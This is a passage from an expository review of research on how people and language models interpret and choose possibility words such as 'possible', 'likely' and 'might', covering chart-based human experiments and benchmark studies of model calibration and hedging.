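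Only 15% of the statements named an extreme value. Most people chose the middle of the chart, which was also the most common value, and called it "likely", "expected", "probable" or "normal". They used 42 different phrases for the battery alone, and "possible" made up 4% of them. So the extremity effect applies to certain phrases, which people don't often use when they want to describe a range.

The task was difficult, and Juanchich and colleagues discarded 26% of the sentences about the battery and 31% of those about the jeans because they made no sense, such as "It is medium that the computer will last hours". But the result held up in better-controlled versions. When 121 Americans chose from a menu of the 15 most frequent phrases, 18% named an extreme value for the battery and 23% did for the jeans. Another version used lopsided charts, in which the most common value was no longer in the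 middle. It showed that people favoured the most common value, which 70% chose for the battery and 63% for the jeans.

The lopsided charts also provide a small test of whether people still link "possible" with extreme values when they choose the word themselves. In the battery story, nine of the 84 participants chose "possible", "unlikely" or "certain", and 44% of them named an extreme value, compared with 1% of everyone else. For the jeans, the figures were 37% and 8%. People who chose these words therefore named extreme values more often than the others did, but much less often than the 73 to 77% seen when the researcher supplies "possible". Too few people chose these words to support a stronger conclusion, and the results combine all three.

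This makes the earlier experiments considerably less important for "it is possible that". A typical speaker describing the batteries would probably use "likely" and say 2.5 hours.

It is harder to tell how readily people would use "can" for these outcomes, because the sentence began with "It is" and nobody could write that the battery "can last 3.5 hours". Juanchich and colleagues mention that this wording excluded verbs like "can" and "will". In Teigen's conversations about risk, "can" was the most common possibility word. Those conversations were about dangers and the charts were about product tests, so the two results don't contradict each other. But an experiment that excludes the most common possibility word can't show that people seldom use possibility words for tail outcomes.

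The purpose of the sentence also matters. The participants were not addressing anyone in particular and may have tried to give a correct, neutral summary. Juanchich and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker with a goal might choose extreme outcomes again, as in the rent experiment. For example, an advertiser and a product tester could describe the same chart differently.

The choice of a middle value doesn't mean that people think any other sentence would be wrong. In a later experiment of the same paper, 86 people saw the battery chart and judged ready-made predictions:

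| Prediction | Judged correct (%) |
|---|---|
| It is likely that the battery will last 2.5 hours | 98 |
| It is possible that it will last 3.5 hours | 84 |
| It will last 1.5 hours | 81 |
| It is unlikely that it will last 4 hours | 77 |
| It is very likely that it will last 3.5 hours | 24 |
| It may last 4 hours | 12 |

People thus accept "possible" for a 5% chance and reject "may" for something that never happened in the tests. This is close to the literal meaning many theories give "possible", which is a chance above zero. Another group of 93 people, who saw no chart, ranked statements about the average, the minimum and the maximum. They ranked "up to 3.5 hours" as the most interesting and the average as slightly more useful. Speakers may well mention the maximum because it is more interesting, even if it isn't the best guide to what will happen.

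People who choose the middle value still overestimate its chance. In the first experiment of 2023, they gave their own predictions an average probability of 64%, but the values they had named occurred about 30% of the time. This was not because they misread the charts. In a version with ranges, people who had picked only the most common interval for the battery estimated the number of batteries in it almost exactly, but put its probability 38 points too high. Overestimation therefore also occurs outside the tail and without possibility words, though the error can be larger for tail outcomes. Juanchich and colleagues mention a climate study in which participants called a sea-level rise of 45 cm possible when the chart gave it a 10% chance, and then put its chance at 50%.

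### "Likely" and "unlikely"

"Likely" has a location on the chart too. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *What is a "likely" amount?*, showed people a bell-shaped chart of the expected cost of a Norwegian road, in millions of pounds, and asked whether various intervals were likely or not. Official scales reserve "likely" for chances above 55, 60 or 66%. The results for three intervals with almost the same chance were:

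| Cost (million pounds) | Chance on the chart (%) | Called "likely" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 17.3 | 24.0 |
| 100 to 110 | 15.0 | 87.5 |
| Above 130 | 18.0 | 28.1 |

Participants also judged the interval from 90 to 120 million, which had a 42% chance. All four intervals should have been "not likely" by the official scales, but no participant judged all four that way.

In a follow-up with 72 Norwegian students, 75% called the middle interval "probable", even though each tail was nearly twice as likely. For the upper tail, the figure was 72%, which Teigen and colleagues think may reflect the popular belief that public projects go over budget. If so, the students were answering partly from what they believed about road projects and not only from the chart. The same could happen in any which-outcome task with a familiar subject.

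In another chart, which showed exam scores for 100 students, the most common score was not at the centre. 25 students scored 7 out of 8, and another 25 scored between 1 and 4. Although the two outcomes were equally probable, about 65% of people called a score of 7 likely, and 20% called a score between 1 and 4 likely. Most participants answered simple questions about the chart correctly, and those who got them all right used "likely" the same way as those who didn't.

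Teigen and colleagues attribute this to representativeness, meaning that people call an outcome likely when it is typical of the range, whatever share of the range it covers. Together with the experiments on "possible", this suggests that people talking about amounts tend to use "certain" for the lowest values, "likely" for the most common and "possible" for the highest. On the battery chart these would be 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 hours, with chances of 10%, about 50% and 5%. These percentages do not follow the weak-to-strong order that people reliably give the words in surveys.

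People use "unlikely" for even more extreme outcomes, beyond the range shown in the chart. When they give a number for "unlikely" or "improbable", they say 10 to 30%. But *Improbable outcomes* (Teigen, Juanchich and Riege, 2013) found that in which-outcome tasks they most often name a value that never occurred, which for the batteries is 4 hours.

This is hard for the account based on implication to explain. If speakers always made the strongest true statement, they would say that the battery is unlikely to last 3.5 hours, because that implies it is also unlikely to last 4. People who name 4 hours say less than they could. They may feel that "possible" already describes 3.5 hours, or that any outcome on the chart has happened and so can't be very unlikely. Either way, they can't be aiming only to be informative.

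Juanchich and colleagues (2013) suggested that printing a number beside a vague word could reduce ambiguity, because people treated numbers fairly literally in their fifth experiment. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *Understanding 'Unlikely (20% Likelihood)' or '20% Likelihood (Unlikely)' Outcomes*, tested this in four experiments, with the word alone, the number alone, the word followed by the number, and the number followed by the word. People named extreme values, including values above the maximum, when they saw "unlikely" alone and also when the number followed it. In effect, they treated a 20% chance as a 0% chance even when the correct figure was printed. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason, because people who were good with numbers and people who were bad with them showed the same preference.

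The conference paper *'Unlikely' Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About 'Unlikely (20% Chance)' Outcomes?* also found a preference for the high end with the mixed format, but people's estimates were more accurate than with the number alone. The mixed format may therefore help on average while some readers still think of an outcome that never happens. Both papers concern "unlikely". It is uncertain whether "can last 3.5 hours (5% of batteries)" would have the same problem, since people who use "can" already choose a value that does occur.

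### "Would not be surprising"

"Would not be surprising" is also a possibility word, but people may not use it the way they use "possible". The five experiments from 2013 didn't include a phrase about surprise, and neither did the 15 phrases that people produced most often in 2023. Anything this section says about it is therefore inferred from how surprise works and from similar phrases.

Surprise depends on what a person expected, so an improbable outcome isn't always surprising. In Teigen's lottery, every ticket has a one-in-a-thousand chance of the top prize. When ticket 617 wins, only its owner is surprised, because the owner expected to lose and winning is very different from losing. To everyone else, 617 is much like the other 999 numbers.

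The battery chart can distinguish between the two explanations of surprise. Most people would expect a battery to last about 2.5 hours. Lifetimes of 1.5 and 3.5 hours are both an hour away from that, but ten batteries lasted 1.5 hours and only five lasted 3.5. If surprise depends on probability, 3.5 hours should be more surprising. If it depends on the contrast with what people expected, the two should be about equally surprising, although a buyer who trusted the brand should find 1.5 hours more surprising.

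"Expected" was among the most common phrases in the 2023 experiments, and most people chose the middle of the chart for it. If "not surprising" means the same as "expected", people should complete "it would not be surprising if the battery lasted ... hours" with 2.5.

But it would be odd to reassure somebody that the most ordinary result wouldn't be a surprise. The phrase seems more natural for a value the listener might have doubted, such as 3 hours or even 3.5. Similarly, a quarter of people used "entirely possible" for the rarest category, apparently to stop a listener from dismissing such an outcome. If so, the answers should move away from the centre of the range, but not necessarily to its end.

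People might use the positive form differently again. Those who put 4 hours after "unlikely" could well do the same after "it would be surprising if the battery lasted". All five durations on the chart, with chances from 5% to 50%, would then count as unsurprising, and the negative phrase would rule out very little. A which-outcome task could test this by giving separate groups "possible", "entirely possible", "expected", "surprising" and "not surprising" with the same chart. It would need one chart with a clear most common value and another with several equally common values, because only the first gives people a single outcome to expect.

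## Tests of the numbers language models give to possibility words

A researcher can give a language model the how-likely task by typing in the question, and can repeat it hundreds of times. A few years ago the answers would have been close to guesswork. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) gave two early models a short description, such as a man in a white shirt taking a picture, followed by two versions of a conclusion, "It is certain that a man takes a picture" and "It is unlikely that a man takes a picture". They checked which version the model treated as more probable text. GPT-2 favoured the right version 46% of the time and RoBERTa 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Two language researchers got 90% right. RoBERTa reached 84% after extra training on examples of the same kind.

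Later models do much better without such training, and researchers can now ask them for a percentage directly.

### Nineteen models and eleven phrases

The broadest test so far is by Petridis and colleagues (August 2026). They gave 19 models eleven words and phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", including only one possibility word, "possible". Eleven of the models came from OpenAI, the newest of them GPT-5.5, and three were Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. The other five were smaller models from Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba. The test left out Google's larger Gemini models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models by the end of 2026.

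The first prompt asked for the probability that "the event described by the word" would happen, as a whole number from 0 (definitely will not happen) through 50 (a coin flip) to 100 (definitely will happen). Petridis and colleagues defined the scale in the prompt because some models had reversed it in early trials. The second prompt asked for the same number and a reason of three or four sentences. Each model answered each of these prompts ten times per phrase. A third prompt, in two steps, tested whether a model's words and numbers were consistent.

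The models put the phrases in the same order as people do, and their numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" matched people's almost perfectly. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average, compared with 37% in the human benchmark, Mosteller and Youtz's 1990 review.

That gap of 14 points depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. It shrinks to 9 points with the average of 42% that Ulmer and colleagues give for people, and to 5 with the 46% in the table that Duan and colleagues compiled. The prompt may also have pulled the answers towards the middle. It gives 50 as the value for an event as likely to happen as not, and a model with no other information about the event could well answer 50. Petridis and colleagues used only one wording of the instructions, so they can't rule this out.

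Even if a model gave "possible" the same number people do, that wouldn't show how the model uses the word. The students in Juanchich and colleagues' experiments also put "possible" near 50%, yet nearly all who saw a chart used it for a battery life with a 5% chance. A model that answers 51% might do the same, or it might use the word only for outcomes with about an even chance. The prompts contained no range of outcomes, so the answers can't show which.

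The number a model gives for a word can also differ from how often the model is right when it uses that word. When Duan and colleagues fitted numbers to GPT-4o's answers to science questions, "can" got 36%, against 57% in their human table, and "likely" got 0%, against 66%. GPT-4o ranks the words much as people do in the how-likely task, so the 0% shouldn't be read as showing that it takes "likely" to mean "impossible". The fit may have had few examples of each phrase, since "can", "very likely" and "reasonable to assume" all received exactly the same value.

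### Higher numbers for "unlikely" and "improbable"

Most models gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher percentages than people do in the 1990 benchmark. They also gave higher percentages for "likely" and "probable".

A calculation that Petridis and colleagues made for another purpose shows roughly how large this shift is. They added up the average percentages for pairs of opposites, which would total 100 if, say, "unlikely" meant 20% and "likely" meant 80%. The total for these two words was 95.7 for the models and 85 for people, so the models' percentages were higher by an average of a little over 5 points per word. For "improbable" and "probable", the totals were about 91 and 84, an average difference of a little under 4 points per word.

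More recent human data would reduce the difference. In Kucharski's survey, the averages for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 91.6, only 4 points below the models' total. So more than half of the apparent shift for this pair could come from comparing 2026 models with surveys that were already old in 1990. Petridis and colleagues mention this possibility themselves.

They also tested whether the shift was larger for the negative words than for the positive ones. With the first prompt, it was larger by 2.1 points on average, but the median difference was 0.9 and the result was of borderline statistical significance. With the second prompt, the difference was not significant.

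If the shift is real, a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will imagine a slightly lower chance than the model gives for the word, which is the practical danger Petridis and colleagues describe. This danger depends on the model using "unlikely" in conversation for the same chances it gives when asked what the word means. Their first two prompts didn't test that.

### When the model has to give a reason

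Asking a model for a reason usually made its ten answers more alike. It also made the models differ more from one another, and it didn't remove the upward shift. Two of the smaller models, Qwen 14B and Llama 3 8B, moved further from the human averages for "possible" and "probable".

The explanations sometimes show what went wrong. GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap model, often gave "impossible" a number near zero, as it should. In other trials it answered 50% because it had no context, and once it read the scale backwards and answered 90%. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, gave "almost certain" a 1% chance in one trial. Its explanation was about how rarely the prompt's text, with its nested quotation marks, would occur in ordinary writing.

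For almost every phrase, several of the larger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gave nearly the same number whether or not they had to explain it, but their answers for "possible" varied much more when they had to explain them. Petridis and colleagues suggest that writing an explanation brings out the two readings of the word that Mosteller and Youtz found in people. This is plausible, but ten answers per model are too few to show whether the numbers form two groups.

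### From a number to a word and back

A model could give sensible numbers for possibility words and still choose words badly when given a number. The roundtrip test checks whether its word-to-number and number-to-word answers agree.

Petridis and colleagues gave each model a random number between 0 and 100 and asked for the word or short phrase that best describes this probability. Then, in a new query that didn't mention the number, they gave the model its own phrase and asked what probability it represents. The roundtrip error is the distance between the original number and the model's answer. They ran five trials for each of 30 random numbers, for a total of 150 per model.

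Suppose the first number is 43 and the model answers "about even". If it later gives 50 as the meaning of "about even", the error is 7 points. If the first number is 5, the model answers "possible", and it later gives 51 for "possible", the error is 46 points.

Some error is unavoidable, because a model that uses only a few phrases has to apply each one to a range of numbers. Suppose its answers in the second step take only *k* different values. The average error is lowest when these values are spread evenly, so that each covers a range 100/*k* points wide. A random number in such a range is on average a quarter of the width away from the middle, so the lowest possible average error is 25/*k* points, or 6.25 points with four values.

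Petridis and colleagues count a model as useful only if its average error is below 25 points. A model that always ended on 50, whatever the question, would have an average error of 25. Random answers would set too easy a standard, because two unrelated random numbers between 0 and 100 are about 33 points apart on average.

| Model | Different final numbers | Lowest achievable error | Average error |
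|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 1.9 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 17 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 2.1 | 12.8 |
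| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 8 | 3.1 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

The last four models in the table failed, but a model can fail this test and still respond to the starting number. For example, a model that turned every number below 60 into 0 and every other number into 100 would have an average error of 26. To check whether the answers depended on the starting numbers, Petridis and colleagues shuffled each model's final numbers among its starting numbers 5,000 times and counted how often the error was as low as the real one. This almost never happened for Qwen 14B and GPT-5.4-nano, so their answers did depend on the starting number. For Mistral 7B it happened in about one shuffle in ten, so its answers could be unrelated to the starting numbers. Llama 3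 8B was a borderline case.

Larger models were generally more accurate than smaller ones from the same family. GPT-5 had an average error of 4.6 points, GPT-5.4-mini 9.0 and GPT-5.4-nano 26.8. Gemma 4 8B varied its wording unusually often. Given the same number five times, it typically used about three different phrases, while GPT-5.4 nearly always repeated the same one.

A low error shows that a model uses possibility words consistently, not that people would understand them. A model that used "likely" for a 10% chance, and then gave 10% as the meaning of "likely", would have no error.

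The roundtrip test comes closer than the first two prompts to showing which word a model would use for a 5% chance. The best models can't have called very low chances "possible" very often, because an error of 46 points in one trial out of ten would alone produce an average error of 4.6. But the prompt asks for a description of a probability and gives "likely", "almost certain" and "unlikely" as examples. Many people would also describe 5% as "very unlikely" if asked this way, and then say the battery "can last 3.5 hours". To find out whether a model does the same, a researcher would have to show it the battery times without the percentage.

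### Phrases in sentences

In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) tested 17 probability phrases in sentences, as people ordinarily use them. For example, they gave models the sentence "They will probably launch before us" and asked for the probability that the other group would launch first. They compared the models' answers with a survey of 123 people. The first version of the paper, from May 2024, covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Llama 2 models and ERNIE-4, which Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text. A journal version followed in 2026.

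In the 2024 results, GPT-3.5's estimates differed significantly from people's for 11 of the 17 phrases, and GPT-4's did for 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and 10 points for "unlikely", but matched it for "about even", "almost certain" and "highly likely". The language of the prompt also affected the estimates for some phrases. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese.

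The 17 phrases did not include "possible", "can", "could" or "might". The results are therefore evidence about verbal probabilities in general, but not direct evidence about possibility words.

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, did include "possible". Tang and colleagues had asked for the model's own probability. Belem and colleagues specified more carefully whose uncertainty they meant, presenting statements like "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asking how likely Sonia thinks rain is. They gave the task to 94 people and ten models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3.

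At first they used statements that nobody could check, such as a claim that someone's boss has two pets. They scored each answer by the share of human answers that matched it exactly. Always giving the most popular human answer would score 27.6%, and the average person scored 17.6%. Gemini scored 25.4% and GPT-4 24.4%, and seven of the ten models did significantly better than the average person. This contradicts Tang and colleagues' result less than it seems to, because a model can be closer to the typical human answer than most people are and still differ from the human distribution, especially since the models' answers varied much less than people's.

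Belem and colleagues then used general-knowledge statements, half of them true and half false. What a speaker means by a word like "possible" shouldn't depend on whether the statement is true, but the six best models gave numbers that were 7 points lower on average for false statements. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People also gave lower numbers for false statements, but the difference was much smaller.

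"Possible" was probably affected so strongly because it fits nearly any chance, whereas "almost certain" fits only a narrow range. If a model doesn't separate the speaker's belief from its own estimate of whether the statement is true, that estimate can shift the number it gives for "possible" more than the number it gives for "almost certain".

The same confusion can change the words a model writes. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines for two short passages in which scientists believed something to be "probable". One passage was about human activity being the main driver of climate change, and the other was about early vaccination raising the risk of autism. ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" the first claim, but for the second it wrote that a study "suggests possible link". The second headline may be closer to the truth, but it understates how likely the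 scientists in the passage thought the claim was.

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on newer models, so it is uncertain whether they still do this. Petridis and colleagues left out the speaker and the statement to study the words alone, so their results can't answer that question. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (November 2026) still relied on the 2024 study as evidence that models have trouble with hedges.

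### What follows from "might"

Someone who understands "might" should know what follows from it, whatever percentage they attach to the word. In July 2026, Hasan, Greff and Grissom tested this in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, using 14,320 yes-or-no questions and 29 models. Most were models that anyone can download, but the test also included Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini.

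A model should accept the inference from "probably" to "might" and reject the reverse. If it is told that Savir will probably be at a party, it should agree that he might be there, since anything probable is also possible. If it is told only that he might be there, it shouldn't agree that he probably will be. A model that made this mistake could mislead people about unlikely outcomes. For example, it could read that a battery "might last 3.5 hours", when five in a hundred do, and tell a buyer that it probably will.

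Across all models and ways of asking, the models answered 74% of the first kind of question correctly and 45% of the second. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because many models preferred one answer regardless of the question. Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest Qwen model, said yes almost every time and still got 55% of questions right overall. Hasan and colleagues therefore calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions where "yes" is correct and questions where "no" is correct, and used the lower of the two as its score. A model that always gives the same answer would score 0%, and one that guesses would score 50%. Only nine models scored above 50%. Gemma 4 31B scored highest, with 68%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 64%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57%.

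These scores probably underestimate the stronger models. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it. They also negated half of the questions, and some of these were ambiguous. Asked "Does it not follow that Savir might be at the party?", a person who thinks it does follow may well answer "yes", but the benchmark counts this as wrong. Only 29% of the answers to questions in this form were marked correct. On questions without negation, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 89% of the valid inferences and rejected 87% of the invalid ones, and Gemma 4 31B got about 98% of each right.

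Even without negation, only ten of the 29 models did better than chance on both valid and invalid inferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted nearly all of the valid ones but rejected only 65% of the invalid ones.

### "May" as permission and "may" as possibility

A model has to recognise that a sentence containing "may" is about likelihood before it can work out how likely something is from that word. "You may leave early" usually gives permission, while "the battery may fail early" is about what could happen. "Must" can likewise express an obligation or a conclusion. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) examined whether seven models distinguish these senses.

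A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Başar and colleagues used these lists instead of asking the models questions. They averaged the lists over many examples of each sense of a word, then checked which average a new example was closer to. When a sentence before the example made the sense clear, this method identified it correctly in 93 to 100% of cases for the three larger models, GPT-2, RoBERTa and Pythia 6.9B. For four very small models, trained on either Wikipedia or speech addressed to children, it was right in only 38 to 74% of cases.

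Without a sentence of context, GPT-2 and Pythia leaned towards the more common sense of each word. In written American English, about 83% of the uses of "may" express possibility. In one set of sentences without context, the method got 99% of these uses right for both models, but only 26 or 27% of the uses that gave permission. For "must", which more often expresses obligation, the pattern was reversed. This supports the idea that models pick up the use of such words from their training text, at least when nothing else in the sentence helps.

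All seven models are small or old by 2026 standards, and Başar and colleagues note that larger models might behave differently. The study also didn't test "can" or "could". "Can" would be a harder case, because "the battery can last 3.5 hours" may describe what the battery is able to do under good conditions or what sometimes happens. A model that reads it as a statement about ability has no basis for connecting it with a percentage.

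## Tests of the words language models choose

Most of the tests described so far give a model a word and ask what it means. An AI assistant usually has the opposite task of choosing words for what it has to report. The roundtrip test touched on this by giving models a bare percentage. Other researchers have examined the words models use when asked to describe a forecast, hedge their own answers or simply write.

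### Choosing a word from a list

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) asked nine models to put another program's forecasts into words. Each forecast consisted of 100 estimates of the same probability, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12 for a catastrophic flood next year. The model had to describe each forecast with one of seven terms that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses: "virtually certain", "very likely", "likely", "about as likely as not", "unlikely", "very unlikely" or "exceptionally unlikely".

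The other program was imaginary. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues drew its estimates at random from beta distributions, which are curves over the range from 0 to 1, so they knew the right answer. They put the peak of the curve at one of ten values from 5% to 95%, and used ten settings for how tightly the estimates clustered around it. Each of these 100 forecasts appeared in six stories, about floods, cancer, allergic reactions to a drug, gambling, restaurants and sightings of the northern lights. They also tried ten values of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 requests per model.

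#### How the score works

They call their main measure a calibration score, but it tests only whether a model uses the terms in the right order. Suppose a model calls forecasts of 5% and 65% "unlikely", and forecasts of 35% and 95% "likely". Each "unlikely" forecast is paired with each "likely" one, which makes four pairs. The "likely" forecast is higher in every pair except 65% and 35%, so the model scores 3/4, or 0.75. A pair of equal forecasts counts as half.

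Cerda-Mardini and colleagues then lower the score if the model leaves some terms unused. They multiply it by the logarithm of the number of terms used, divided by the logarithm of seven. With two terms the factor is 0.36, so the final score of the model in the example is 0.27.

Middling scores are hard to interpret. A model that picked among all seven terms at random would score about 0.5, and a much more useful model that used only three terms, in perfect order, would score 0.56. A high score is easier to interpret, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the terms at sensible probabilities. A model that started using "virtually certain" at 65% could still have every term in order.

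| Model | Score for likelihood terms | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.96 |

Consistency is the share of pairs among the ten repetitions in which the model chose the same term both times. DeepSeek R1 7B was very consistent and had the lowest score, as would be expected if it gave nearly the same answer for every forecast.

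In all six stories, GPT-5.4 used one term for each of the ten peaks and moved up the list in steps. It was the only large, recent commercial model in the test. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that models in general are consistent but miscalibrated, though their evidence comes mostly from small models. GPT-5.4's results are probably more representative of the assistants most people use.

They also compared each forecast with the midpoint of a published range for the chosen term. The average gap was 8 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 24 to 41 points for seven of the other models. All nine models tended to choose terms that overstate the likelihood, though for GPT-5.4 this tendency amounted to only one point.

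Telling the models the peak didn't improve any model's score, so the small models' difficulty seems to lie in choosing the word rather than in finding the peak in a list of 100 decimals.

The models also had to rate how certain each forecast was, on a scale from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". No model scored above 0.40, and they mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". The test's design may partly explain this, because even in the most scattered forecasts the standard deviation of the estimates was only about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would have been an odd description of any of them. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the answers against the variance of the forecasts instead, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

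#### No possibility word on the list

None of the seven terms is a possibility word, so when the forecast was 5%, GPT-5.4 could choose among three kinds of "unlikely" but couldn't write that a flood "could happen". A model may use these terms perfectly and still write "could" when it can choose any words.

The 100 numbers also differ from the 100 batteries in the laptop chart. Each battery is an outcome, so someone describing the chart has to choose which outcome to mention. The numbers in the forecast are all estimates of the chance of a flood, the outcome given in the question.

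The stakes of a story had no systematic effect on the scores. People hedge more when the consequences are serious, but the scores might not show whether models do too. A model that chose a milder term for every cancer forecast could keep all its terms in order, and its score might hardly change.

### How often hedged answers are right

Possibility words appear when models answer factual questions. Duan and colleagues used a method called VOCAL to fit a number to each uncertainty phrase. They first gave models a list of these phrases and told them to work such phrases naturally into their answers and list the ones they had used. The researchers then marked the answers right or wrong.

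VOCAL computes an answer's confidence as the average of the numbers assigned to its phrases. The penalty for an answer with confidence c is −log(c) if the answer is right and −log(1 − c) if it is wrong. The method searches for the numbers that minimize the average penalty.

In an invented example, twenty answers contain only "likely", and 16 of them are right. Another twenty contain both "likely" and "might", and 12 of those are right. The penalty is smallest when the confidence in each group equals the share of right answers, which is 80% in the first group and 60% in the second. "Likely" therefore gets 80%. The average of 80% and the number for "might" has to be 60%, so "might" gets 40%, even though 60% of the answers containing it were right.

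Now suppose only five answers contain both phrases. If three of them are right, "might" still gets 40%, but one fewer right answer would lower that to 0%, and one more would raise it to 80%.

Duan and colleagues fitted their numbers to 300 questions from each dataset and don't give the count for each phrase. They also print no fitted number for "possible" or for "might" on its own. These are some of the numbers they do print, next to the human averages they compiled:

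| Phrase | People (%) | GPT-4o, science (%) | GPT-3.5, science (%) | GPT-3.5, medicine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 57 | 36 | 72 | – |
| Could be | 47 | – | – | 99.5 |
| May be | – | – | – | 99.9 |
| Might have | – | 0 | – | – |
| Likely | 66 | 0 | – | 99.7 |
| Highly likely | – | – | – | 0.8 |
| Not completely confident | – | – | 76 | 0.3 |

It is hard to believe that GPT-3.5 was almost always right when it wrote "likely" and almost always wrong when it wrote "highly likely". The value for "not completely confident" fell from 76% to 0.3% when the subject changed from science to medicine. Small counts would produce such jumps. In GPT-4o's science answers, seven other phrases have the same value as "can", including "because", which expresses no doubt.

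"Can" is also a problem in science answers because it sometimes describes an ability and expresses no doubt about the answer, as in "plants can make their own food". A number fitted to such sentences measures how often the model answers questions about plants correctly, which has little to do with how the model would describe a battery.

VOCAL also pulls the estimates for similar phrases together, to steady those for rare phrases. It measures similarity by the three-character sequences that two phrases share, if "3-gram" has its usual meaning for short phrases. By this measure "possible" and "impossible" are very similar, because six of the eight sequences in "impossible" also occur in "possible". The pull is weak, but these two words have opposite meanings, so their estimates should not be pulled together.

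The fitted numbers can still help catch wrong answers. With the human averages, GPT-4o's right answers to school mathematics problems sounded more confident than its wrong ones in only 41% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing. With the fitted numbers, the figure rose to about 60%.

### How firmly a model holds a hedged answer

A model that hedges exactly when it is unsure could still score poorly in a test like this, because it is sometimes sure and wrong. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, therefore compared hedges with how firmly a model holds to its answer, whether or not the answer is right. They tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions.

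Researchers told each model to hedge its answers precisely, with at most one hedge per sentence. Then they asked the same question 20 more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the first. If a model says that a laptop went on sale "possibly in 2019", and 6 of the 20 new answers give another year, its confidence in that sentence is 70%. The model's number for "possibly" is its average confidence across all the sentences where it used the word.

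For Qwen3 32B, some of these averages were:

| Phrase | PopQA (%) | SimpleQA (%) | HaluEval (%) | SciQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 63 | 57 | 66 | 96 |
| Might | 55 | 61 | 46 | 86 |
| Possibly | 50 | 50 | 24 | 86 |

PopQA and SimpleQA contain questions about facts that are often obscure, SciQ contains science exam questions, and HaluEval contains questions about whether a given response includes invented claims. Across all 11 sets, "might" ranged from 46 to 88% and "possibly" from 24 to 89%, so an answer with "possibly" in one subject can be firmer than an answer with "likely" in another.

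The order was more sensible within a subject. "Possibly" had a lower average than "likely" in all 11 sets, and "might" did in ten. But the differences were often small, and the order of the hedges varied considerably between sets. Liu and Cohan measured this variation with a rank correlation, in which 1 means the same order in every set. When they counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases, Qwen3 32B scored 0.88 and GPT-5 scored 0.83. When they left it out, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.33. Most of the models reliably separated hedged sentences from unhedged ones but were much less reliable in choosing between hedges.

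These averages are far above 5%, which the design makes almost inevitable. A model normally answers a question with the outcome to which it assigns the highest probability, so the hedge is attached to that outcome. It would be strange for a model to answer "possibly 2014" if it assigned 2019 a much higher probability.

HaluEval, whose questions have only two answers, is a partial exception. Qwen3 32B's confidence in its "possibly" answers there averaged 24%, so it usually gave the opposite answer when asked again. A model might reasonably answer that a response "possibly" contains an invented claim when its confidence in that is below 50%. Of these results, this is the closest to using a possibility word for a less likely outcome, but a chance of about one in four is still some way from the tail of the battery chart.

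### Hedging with and without an instruction

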